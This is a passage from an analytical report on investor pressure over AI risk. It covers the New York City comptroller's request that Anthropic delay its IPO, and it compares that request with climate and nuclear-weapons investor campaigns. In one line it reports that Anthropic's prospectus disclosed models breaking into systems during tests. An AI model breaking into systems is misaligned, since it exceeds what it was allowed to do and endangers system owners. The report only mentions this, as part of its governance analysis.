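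| Underwriters should postpone the IPO | SOC Investment Group, to three banks | The sale went ahead |
| Resolve safety and governance concerns before listing | Levine | Partly met at most. Anthropic opened talks with Levine and gave METR access |
| Deal with the weakness of shareholders' rights | Levine in November | The founders kept their 50.1% and the trust kept its power over the board |
| Be cautious about buying | SOC Investment Group, to investors | Anthropic sold the shares, and they opened 34% above the offer price |

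The third row is the hardest to judge. Anthropic discussed safety with buyers, and one of the 11 chapters in the video it made for them was about "Frontier and safety research", according to Anthropic. Al Bayan also notes that Anthropic said in its prospectus that it might slow or stop development if the risks went beyond the available safeguards. But Levine's request, as the press reported it, set no test for when Anthropic had done enough, so he and the company could disagree about whether it had answered him and nobody else could settle the matter.

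After the listing, Anthropic delayed training its next model. This was close to what Levine wanted on pace, but there is no sign that his letter influenced the decision.

### How much leverage did the city have?

New York City's pension funds, which provide benefits to more than 750,000 people, held about $330 billion at the end of August 2026. Only about $7 million of that was in Anthropic, according to the comptroller's office, as cited in 东方财富网's *纽约市审计长要求Anthropic推迟IPO 直到AI风险得到更好控制* (2026). This is about $9 per member, or $2 of every $100,000 in assets. The NYC Comptroller gives the October total as $325.4 billion, so the funds had shrunk since August by more than 600 times their stake in Anthropic.

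An investor's influence over an IPO depends on how much money it might put in, so even one with a small existing stake can have some. Levine does not appear to have threatened to withhold money from the offering. If he had withheld 0.1% of the funds' assets, or $330 million, other buyers would probably have taken the shares, since that is about 0.4% of what Anthropic raised.

Anthropic also had investors with far more money and a commercial reason to want it to grow. Google bought about $10 billion of shares, roughly 1,400 times the city's stake, and the chip supplier Broadcom bought about $1 billion, as Zinner reports. Google's purchase partly replaced other financing, since it halved the further $20 billion that Anthropic could request from Google.

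Companies postpone IPOs when they expect too little demand. According to *Anthropic 拚 2 兆美元 IPO 紐約審計長警告 AI 風險* (方, 2026), rising interest rates had made buyers choosier that autumn, and the smart ring maker Oura and an insurance firm both postponed their listings. Only five larger companies listed in September, raising $1.9 billion. Anthropic had an ordinary commercial reason to wait but went ahead. A few letters were unlikely to stop it unless they persuaded big buyers not to buy shares.

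The three signatories of the SpaceX letter might have been more effective acting together. If each had withheld 1% of its assets from Anthropic's offering, the total would have been more than $10 billion, or about 13% of the money raised. But a fund would rarely put that much into a single IPO, so the company might not have believed them. Much of their money also tracks indexes, and index funds would buy the shares within weeks regardless of what the officials had written.

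### Pension funds that gained from the listing

Some pension funds had good reason to hope Levine would fail. In October, The Information reported in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds* that the listing could bring state funds large gains. Pension funds often hold stakes in private companies through outside managers, as New York City's funds did.

Suppose a state fund's manager had bought $20 million of Anthropic shares at a tenth of the offer price. At the offer price of $83, they would be worth $200 million, and a listing would let the manager sell them and return the cash. Early investors usually have to wait some months before selling, so the final gain would depend on the price by then. A year's delay would have made the fund wait longer with its gain still at risk. Its trustees could have argued that their own members' interests required them to oppose Levine's request.

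Levine owes no duty to another state's pensioners, so their windfall does not show that he was wrong. Pension funds found it hard to act together because, as the windfall illustrates, their interests differed. A fund with a large early stake wants the company to list at a high price, while a fund that will own it mainly through an index would prefer to buy later, at a lower price and with more information.

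Anyone who bought at the opening price of $111.50 had lost about 20% on paper by the close on 20 November, while those who paid $83 were still 7% ahead. Large American investors have to report their end-of-year shareholdings to the SEC by mid-February 2027. Those reports should make it clearer which pension funds own the stock, but they won't show whether a fund chose Anthropic or bought it because an index required it.

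### Did the request serve the city's pensioners?

Levine's supporters can point out that his funds would soon own more of Anthropic whatever he thought of the company. His spokesperson said the funds would automatically become long-term investors once Anthropic joined indexes such as the Russell 3000, which covers about 3,000 American companies. Suppose the city has $100 billion in funds that follow that index. If Anthropic starts at 0.1% of the index because most of its shares can't be traded yet, the city will own $100 million of it. If that weight later rises to 1%, the city will own $1 billion, and a 30% fall in the share price after a safety incident would cost it $300 million.

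The request also put little money at risk. If a delay had cut the value of the $7 million stake by 10%, the loss would have been $700,000, or less than a dollar per member. Levine based his case on the share price and on concerns Anthropic itself had raised, so he did not need members to agree with his personal views on AI.

The funds have more choice than the word "automatically" suggests, though, because their trustees could ask for an index without Anthropic. If Anthropic had a weight of 0.1% and its shares doubled, leaving it out would cost the city about $100 million, or 0.03% of its total assets. The city was also exposed to Anthropic before the listing through Amazon and Google, which together owned about 28% of the company. If the city's funds hold 0.1% of each of those two companies, their indirect share of a $2 trillion Anthropic is worth about $560 million, or 80 times the stake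 that the comptroller's office reported.

Those indirect holdings give Levine more reason to care about Anthropic's safety but less reason to object to the IPO. Anthropic could have kept training models as a private company, with the same danger to the city's portfolio and to the public, and it would have had to disclose less. Levine wanted transparency, and the listing he tried to delay produced a great deal of it. The prospectus included details about models breaking into systems during tests, the founders' votes and the company's enormous computing bills.

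A listing can make a company less careful in other ways. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that Anthropic will spend its first years on the market asking investors for patience while it burns billions of dollars. Public shareholders may lose that patience, and employees with shares will see the price every day. But private investors had also invested on terms that rewarded growth, so it is unclear whether delaying the listing would have made the company safer.

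Critics can also object to the kind of request Levine made. A fund that thinks shares are too risky normally declines to buy them. Levine asked the company not to offer them to anybody, including investors who had read the warnings and wanted to buy. The SEC is responsible for deciding whether a prospectus gives the public enough information, and legislators are responsible for deciding whether AI development is too dangerous to continue. Levine is also an elected politician, and a letter to a company as prominent as Anthropic brings publicity that a letter about a lesser-known company would not. The five funds have their own trustees, and none of the boards appears to have voted on the request.

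The last of these complaints is the most useful, because a board vote would have made it clearer that the request came from the funds and not just from the comptroller. The others do not show that he overstepped, because investors routinely tell companies when and how to raise money, and Anthropic was free to ignore him. 方's article says Levine described safety, governance and compliance as "non-financial factors" that investors increasingly consider. If that is a fair translation, the phrase undercuts his own argument about the share price and could cause him trouble in a state with stricter fiduciary rules.

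On the available evidence, Levine had a legitimate reason to write, but he made a request that Anthropic was almost certain to refuse and that might not have reduced the risk. He could have asked the company to publish METR's terms before it priced the shares, including which models METR could test, for how long, and whether Anthropic could block its findings. Anthropic would have lost little by agreeing, other pension funds could have supported the request without giving up a windfall, and everyone would have known by 18 November whether the company had agreed.

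## Did investor pressure on climate change work, and does the comparison hold?

Anthropic listed on schedule despite the letters, but one refusal is too little evidence to judge what investor pressure can do. Investors have pressed oil, coal and power companies over climate change for much longer. They have replaced directors, sold shares and organised hundreds of institutions into a single campaign. Economists have measured some of the results.

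Gosling, who reviewed that research, argues that pressure reduces emissions only if investors do something that affects a company, its managers respond by changing what the company does, and nobody else cancels out the change. An investor who wants safer AI needs the same three things to happen.

### A small fund wins seats at ExxonMobil

Engine No. 1, an investment firm with about $250 million in assets and a 0.02% stake in ExxonMobil, launched in December 2020 and soon proposed four new directors for the company. It argued that Exxon had performed poorly, had too few directors with energy experience, and was slow to prepare for a world that uses less oil. Exxon responded by adding three new directors of its own choice. Before the shareholder vote, it also announced a low-carbon business and stronger plans to cut its own emissions, according to Inside Climate News' *The Activist Investor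 Who Shook Up the Board at ExxonMobil*.

In May 2021 shareholders elected three of the four candidates, Gregory Goff, Kaisa Hietala and Alexander Karsner, to a board of 12. The result was a surprise partly because individuals, who tend to support management, held about 47% of the shares. *Was the Exxon Fight a Bellwether?* (Ball, Miller and Westcott 2021) lists how the big institutions voted. BlackRock supported all three winners, while Vanguard and State Street each supported two. CalPERS and Legal & General voted for all four candidates. Of the proxy advisers, ISS recommended three candidates and Glass Lewis two.

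Karsner beat the nearest Exxon nominee by about 73 million votes. BlackRock held 283 million shares, so Karsner would almost certainly have lost without its support. Engine No. 1 supplied the candidates and the argument but needed the index managers' votes.

BlackRock said it voted out of concern about Exxon's long-term financial performance, and ISS thought Engine No. 1's case was essentially about how well Exxon ran its business. The result therefore shows that large managers will remove directors who they think are losing them money, but not whether they would make Exxon less profitable to protect the rest of their portfolios, as universal ownership would sometimes require.

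### What Exxon did afterwards

Exxon expanded its oil business. In May 2024 it completed the $60 billion purchase of Pioneer Natural Resources, a large producer in the Permian Basin, an American oil region. *The Revolution That Wasn't* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2024) puts Exxon's production there at the equivalent of 500,000 barrels a day at the time of the vote and 1.3 million after the purchase. Exxon plans to reach about 2.5 million by 2030 (ExxonMobil, 2025). The three directors went along with the Pioneer deal, and a spokesman for Engine No. 1 defended it by saying the world needs oil and gas in the short term.

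In December 2024, Exxon was pursuing up to $30 billion of lower-emission investments (ExxonMobil, 2024). A year later, it had cut the figure to about $20 billion and said the pace would depend on government policy and on whether markets developed.

Exxon's own operations provide the best evidence that the pressure achieved something. In 2021 the company set goals for cutting emissions per unit of output by 2030, and it now expects to meet all of them in 2026. But if emissions per barrel fall by 25% and production rises by 40%, total emissions still rise by 5%. The goals also leave out the emissions from burning the oil, which are far larger.

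Exxon did not turn away from oil after Engine No. 1 won a quarter of the board seats, but we cannot know what the company would have done without the new directors. Oil prices jumped after the vote, which would have tempted any board to produce more. A different board might have spent even less on cleaner businesses. Andrew Behar, the president of As You Sow, told the New York Times that Engine No. 1 had made no "discernible difference" to how Exxon addresses climate change, and the fund disputed this.

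### Exxon sues its shareholders

In January 2024 Exxon asked a federal court in Texas to let it leave a climate proposal off its ballot. Arjuna Capital, an American investment firm, and Follow This, a Dutch campaign group, had filed the proposal, which asked Exxon to cut emissions faster, including those from customers' use of its products. They withdrew it soon after Exxon sued, but Exxon continued the suit and said it had a responsibility to fight an "extreme agenda". The judge dismissed the case that June, after Arjuna promised not to file such proposals at Exxon again. Exxon got what it wanted, but the court never ruled on whether it could have excluded the proposal.

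Neither of the two shareholder proposals voted on at Exxon's 2026 meeting was about climate, according to the company's published results. The lawsuit may have deterred filers, since legal fees that are trivial for Exxon could ruin a small firm. But support for environmental proposals had already been falling, and the SEC made it easier to exclude proposals in 2025, so we cannot isolate the lawsuit's effect. At the same meeting, 71.3% of the votes favoured moving Exxon's legal home to Texas, where the law lets companies make shareholder proposals harder to file.

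An AI developer could copy Exxon's tactic of suing shareholders over a proposal. Because the SEC's staff no longer rules on whether companies may exclude proposals, a company that wants certainty has more reason to go to court. A religious order that files a proposal on AI testing would have to consider whether it could afford to defend a lawsuit.

### Seven hundred investors and mixed progress

Climate Action 100+ has tried persuasion on a much larger scale. Investors launched it in 2017 to press the companies that emit the most greenhouse gas to cut their emissions, make their boards responsible for climate risk and disclose more. In its second phase, which began in 2023, members were supposed to get companies to cut emissions and not just talk about cutting them. Wilkes reported in *Big investor group urges action, not words, to meet climate goals* that it then had more than 700 member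 firms managing $68 trillion. The Collective Impact Coalition for Ethical AI has 64 investors managing about a sixth as much.

The results have been modest for a group of that size. Climate Action 100+ (2025) assessed 164 companies in October 2025 and called their progress mixed. IPE reported that the previous year's assessment found limited progress in aligning companies' investment plans with the Paris climate agreement. Changing those plans, for example by no longer building oil platforms, costs a company more than publishing a target.

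These assessments also cannot show how much of the progress investors caused. During the same years, the companies faced new laws and pressure from customers, and renewable energy became cheaper. A fair test would compare them with similar companies the group did not target, but the group chose its targets because they were unusually large emitters.

Between June 2023 and late 2024, 71 investors left Climate Action 100+. IPE reports that 45 of them, mostly American, chose to leave, and the other 26 left for administrative reasons such as mergers. They were a small share of its 700 members, but they included J.P. Morgan Asset Management, State Street and PIMCO, and BlackRock moved its membership to an affiliate outside the United States, according to ISS's *Climate Action 100 trends and expectations for 2026*. Several of these departures came before the states' antitrust suit over coal, so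 the suit cannot explain them, although politicians had already threatened legal action. According to ECGI, Condon thinks the antitrust suits have since had a chilling effect.

The group tries to limit this legal danger by requiring members to decide for themselves how to vote and what to buy or sell. Climate Action 100+'s *Progress Update 2025* (2026) warns them that even exchanging information can look like an unlawful agreement. Requiring separate decisions also weakens the group, because a company knows that the members have not agreed to vote together.

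Many investors have continued their climate work more quietly. Ceres' *North American investors are forging ahead on climate action, just more quietly* found in September 2026 that most large North American institutions still prioritised managing climate risk. But Ceres campaigns for such work, and investors can prioritise a risk without changing any company's behaviour. GreenMoney's *Investors Ignoring Climate are Risking Our Future, and Theirs. Let’s Fix That*, by two climate campaigners, reports that 30 asset managers put more than $17 billion into new bonds from companies developing fossil fuel projects between January 2024 and June 2025, and that 81% of the managers' votes at such companies supported the board.

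### Does engagement change what companies do?

Elroy Dimson, Oğuzhan Karakaş and Xi Li studied a large asset manager's private engagement with American companies between 1999 and 2009. They counted a request as successful when the company did what the manager asked. Gosling reports a success rate of 13% for environmental and social requests and 10% for climate change requests. When investors worked together, the rate approached 50%.

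That is encouraging for investors who want to write jointly to AI developers, but the comparison may overstate the value of working together. Investors choose which companies to approach, and they may save joint campaigns for requests that companies are likely to accept. Many of the requests were also easy to meet, such as publishing information or starting an environmental programme.

Other researchers have found success rates between 22% and 53% for environmental requests, usually letting the investor judge what counted as success. The improvements they could measure were much smaller than these rates suggest. Gosling translates them into a ranking of 100 companies by environmental performance and finds that a company typically moves up three or four places after a successful engagement, and 15 at most.

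José Azar and his co-authors found that companies in which the asset managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street own more shares tend to emit less, particularly where the managers were more likely to have engaged with them. To test whether index funds simply happen to own more of the cleaner companies, the researchers studied companies that moved between the Russell 1000 and the Russell 2000, two American share indexes. Such a move changes how much the three managers own for reasons that have little to do with emissions. The results supported the view that greater ownership by the three managers lowers emissions, though the researchers did not call this proof.

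The effect was also small. An increase of one standard deviation in the three managers' ownership was associated with a one-time reduction in emissions of about 2%, rather than 2% every year. A company could have achieved that reduction by selling a high-emitting plant to another company.

Florian Heeb and Julian Kölbel ran the most convincing test of whether investor pressure causes companies to act, because they randomly chose which companies got a letter. An index provider wrote to 300 of 1,227 companies and told them to set a science-based emissions target or lose their place in its climate indexes. After a year, 21% of them had committed to a target, compared with 15.7% of the companies that received no letter, so the letters produced about 16 extra commitments.

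An inexpensive letter with a credible threat can evidently persuade some companies. But the experiment measured promises, not emissions, and it excluded the companies that Climate Action 100+ was engaging, which were the largest emitters. An AI fund should be equally careful about treating a published safety policy as evidence of a safer model.

Most of these studies found that successful engagement also raised the company's share price or lowered its risk, so investors were mostly asking for things that suited the company anyway. The studies offer some support for asking Alphabet to publish how outsiders test its AI models, but almost no evidence on whether it would agree to an expensive delay for the sake of everyone else.

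### Does selling shares make money more expensive?

Campaigners who give up on engagement often ask funds to sell their shares. A sale takes no money from the company directly, but if enough funds refuse to own the shares, the price may fall, and the company would then have to sell a larger stake to raise the same amount. Economists call this a rise in the company's cost of capital, the return that investors demand for funding it.

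Gosling finds that investors' preferences might raise the cost of equity by 0.5 to 2 percentage points and the cost of borrowing by up to 0.2 points, though results differ between studies. One estimate is that it would take a ten-point rise to give the heaviest emitters the same incentive as a carbon tax of $100 a tonne.

Managers may not react even to the smaller rise. More than 60% of them leave the rate they use to judge new investments unchanged for as long as five years. In one study of share sales unrelated to the environment, the companies under the heaviest selling pressure cut their investment by only about 4%. Samuel Hartzmark and Kelly Shue found that a polluting company short of money may cut its green projects first, so selling its shares could make it pollute more.

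Refusing to lend looks more promising. Daniel Green and Boris Vallee studied banks that restricted lending to coal. Power companies that relied on those banks closed coal plants early at a 41% higher rate than they otherwise would have. Gosling puts the normal rate at about 3% a year, so the policies led to roughly one extra closure a year for every 100 plants. Coal was already in decline in the countries where the policies worked best, which probably helped them work.

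AI developers borrow heavily, but lenders are still keen to fund them. If some lenders refused and this raised the interest rate on $10 billion of Anthropic's debt by 0.2 percentage points, the company would pay an extra $20 million a year, a tiny fraction of its revenue. Refusing to lend at any interest rate would matter far more, but only if most large lenders did so.

Even a successful investor campaign can move the harm to another owner. Over one decade, institutional investors' portfolios became much less carbon-intensive, but emissions did not fall to match. Ran Duchin and his co-authors found that companies under pressure over industrial pollution generally sold the polluting plants, and total pollution did not fall.

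### The campaign against nuclear weapons

Investors have tried to reduce other catastrophic risks too. Don't Bank on the Bomb, a campaign linked to the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, publishes reports naming the companies that make nuclear weapons and the institutions that fund them. *Financing Our Final Hour* (Kemp, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Norwegian sovereign wealth fund, the Dutch pension fund ABP and 22 other institutions have adopted comprehensive bans on investing in such companies.

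The bans have done the companies little financial harm. Kemp and colleagues argue that campaigners' main aim is to make an industry disreputable so that governments find it easier to regulate. Investor campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions were part of wider movements that led to treaties banning both. It is hard to know how much the investors contributed, since diplomats, charities and survivors were campaigning at the same time. A treaty banning nuclear weapons followed in 2017, but no nuclear-armed country joined it.

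Kemp and colleagues interviewed 11 people involved in investor campaigns and concluded that campaigns work best when they are well organised, have an obvious villain, can offer investors a better alternative, and have real leverage over the companies. Relying on judgement rather than measurement, they rated climate change high on villain, alternative and leverage. They rated advanced AI "mixed" on villain and alternative and "medium" on leverage, and it had no campaign. Investors have since begun to organise, but the other ratings still look about right.

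Many arms companies could give up their nuclear weapons contracts and survive on other work. Alphabet could also survive without frontier AI, at least for a while, but Anthropic and OpenAI have little else to sell. Kemp and colleagues think shareholder pressure is unlikely to work when the dangerous activity is a company's whole business. That may be too pessimistic about AI, because a developer can make its models safer without ceasing to make them, whereas making a warhead safer doesn't change its destructive purpose.

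### Climate and AI compared

The table compares the two problems from the point of view of an investor who wants to influence companies.

| | Climate change | Catastrophic AI risk | Easier for investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of harm | Tonnes of greenhouse gas | No agreed measure | Climate |
| Scenarios | Standard sets, including one from central banks | No widely accepted set | Climate |
| Disclosure | Established reporting standards | New laws in California and the EU, with much of the detail confidential | Climate |
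| Speed | Harm builds up over decades | Possibly years, with new models every few weeks | Mixed |
| Number of companies | 164 in one campaign's latest assessment | A handful of frontier developers | AI |
| Control | Shareholders could replace Exxon's directors | Founders, a trust or a foundation control most developers | Climate |
| Portfolio's dependence on the product | Small | Large | Climate |
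| Rivals filling the gap | State-owned and private producers | Private and foreign developers | Neither |

### Where AI is easier

There are so few frontier AI developers that an investor can identify the main ones in an afternoon and read their safety documents in a few weeks. A small group of funds could realistically employ one or two experts to follow the whole industry. But with so few companies, success is also a matter of luck. If a letter raised each developer's chance of agreeing by five percentage points, as in the emissions experiment, sending it to seven developers would produce about 0.35 additional agreements on average. Most such campaigns would achieve nothing, and a few would change a very important company.

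Some developers also warn about the danger themselves. Oil companies have a long record of misrepresenting climate science, so investors had to spend years establishing that there was a problem. AI investors don't have to do that with Anthropic, because its prospectus describes the danger, but this gives them no leverage. Engine No. 1 could argue that Exxon's board did not understand the energy transition and nominate directors who did. Investors can't make the same case against Anthropic, because its leaders understand the risk at least as well as their shareholders do and have decided to build the technology anyway.

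Developers depend on scarce, highly skilled staff, who may care about safety more than shareholders do. Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone images, known as Project Maven, after employees protested. Kemp and colleagues suggest that founder control can also help, because a company can change quickly once its founder is persuaded, though this depends entirely on the founder being willing to listen.

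### Where AI is harder

Investors may run out of time to influence AI developers. Kemp and colleagues suggest trying shareholder pressure if it can reasonably be expected to change a company within roughly five to ten years, depending on how urgent the threat is. Leading AI developers release a notable model about every five weeks. If a fund's proposal fails and the fund files again the next year, the company may already have replaced the model in question twice. But because the risk is near, spending money to address it is easier to justify.

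AI investors lack a good measure of harm, which will cause trouble even if developers cooperate. Climate campaigners can add up a company's emissions and discover that they are rising despite an admirable policy. AI investors can count outside tests or the days that testers spent with a model, but a developer could improve both numbers while its models became more dangerous. Climate engagement mostly won disclosure and targets, even though investors had a good measure of harm. If AI investors also win only disclosure and targets, they will find it harder to notice.

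An activist fund like Engine No. 1 would also struggle to find a target other than Microsoft or Amazon. The asset managers who supported the Exxon campaign did so on financial grounds, so the most plausible imitation would accuse one of those two companies of wasting money on AI. Such a campaign might slow the company's AI development, but the new directors would have no particular reason to care about safety and could cut the safety budget along with other spending.

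Funds also have more to lose from pressing AI companies hard than from pressing energy companies. Kemp and colleagues cite a study of large American companies over three decades, which found that excluding the energy sector changed returns by only 0.03 percentage points. AI companies and their suppliers now make up about a fifth of a world share index. A trustee who was willing to press Exxon may hesitate to demand anything that could slow the companies producing much of the fund's growth.

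Finally, climate investors could offer companies and their customers alternatives. Coal lending restrictions worked best where wind, solar and gas were already becoming cheaper. Frontier models have no comparable substitute, and Kemp and colleagues point out that the same developer may be doing both the dangerous work and the safety research. A fund that sells Alphabet to buy Anthropic has moved its money to a company that warns more forcefully about the technology but is building it just as fast.
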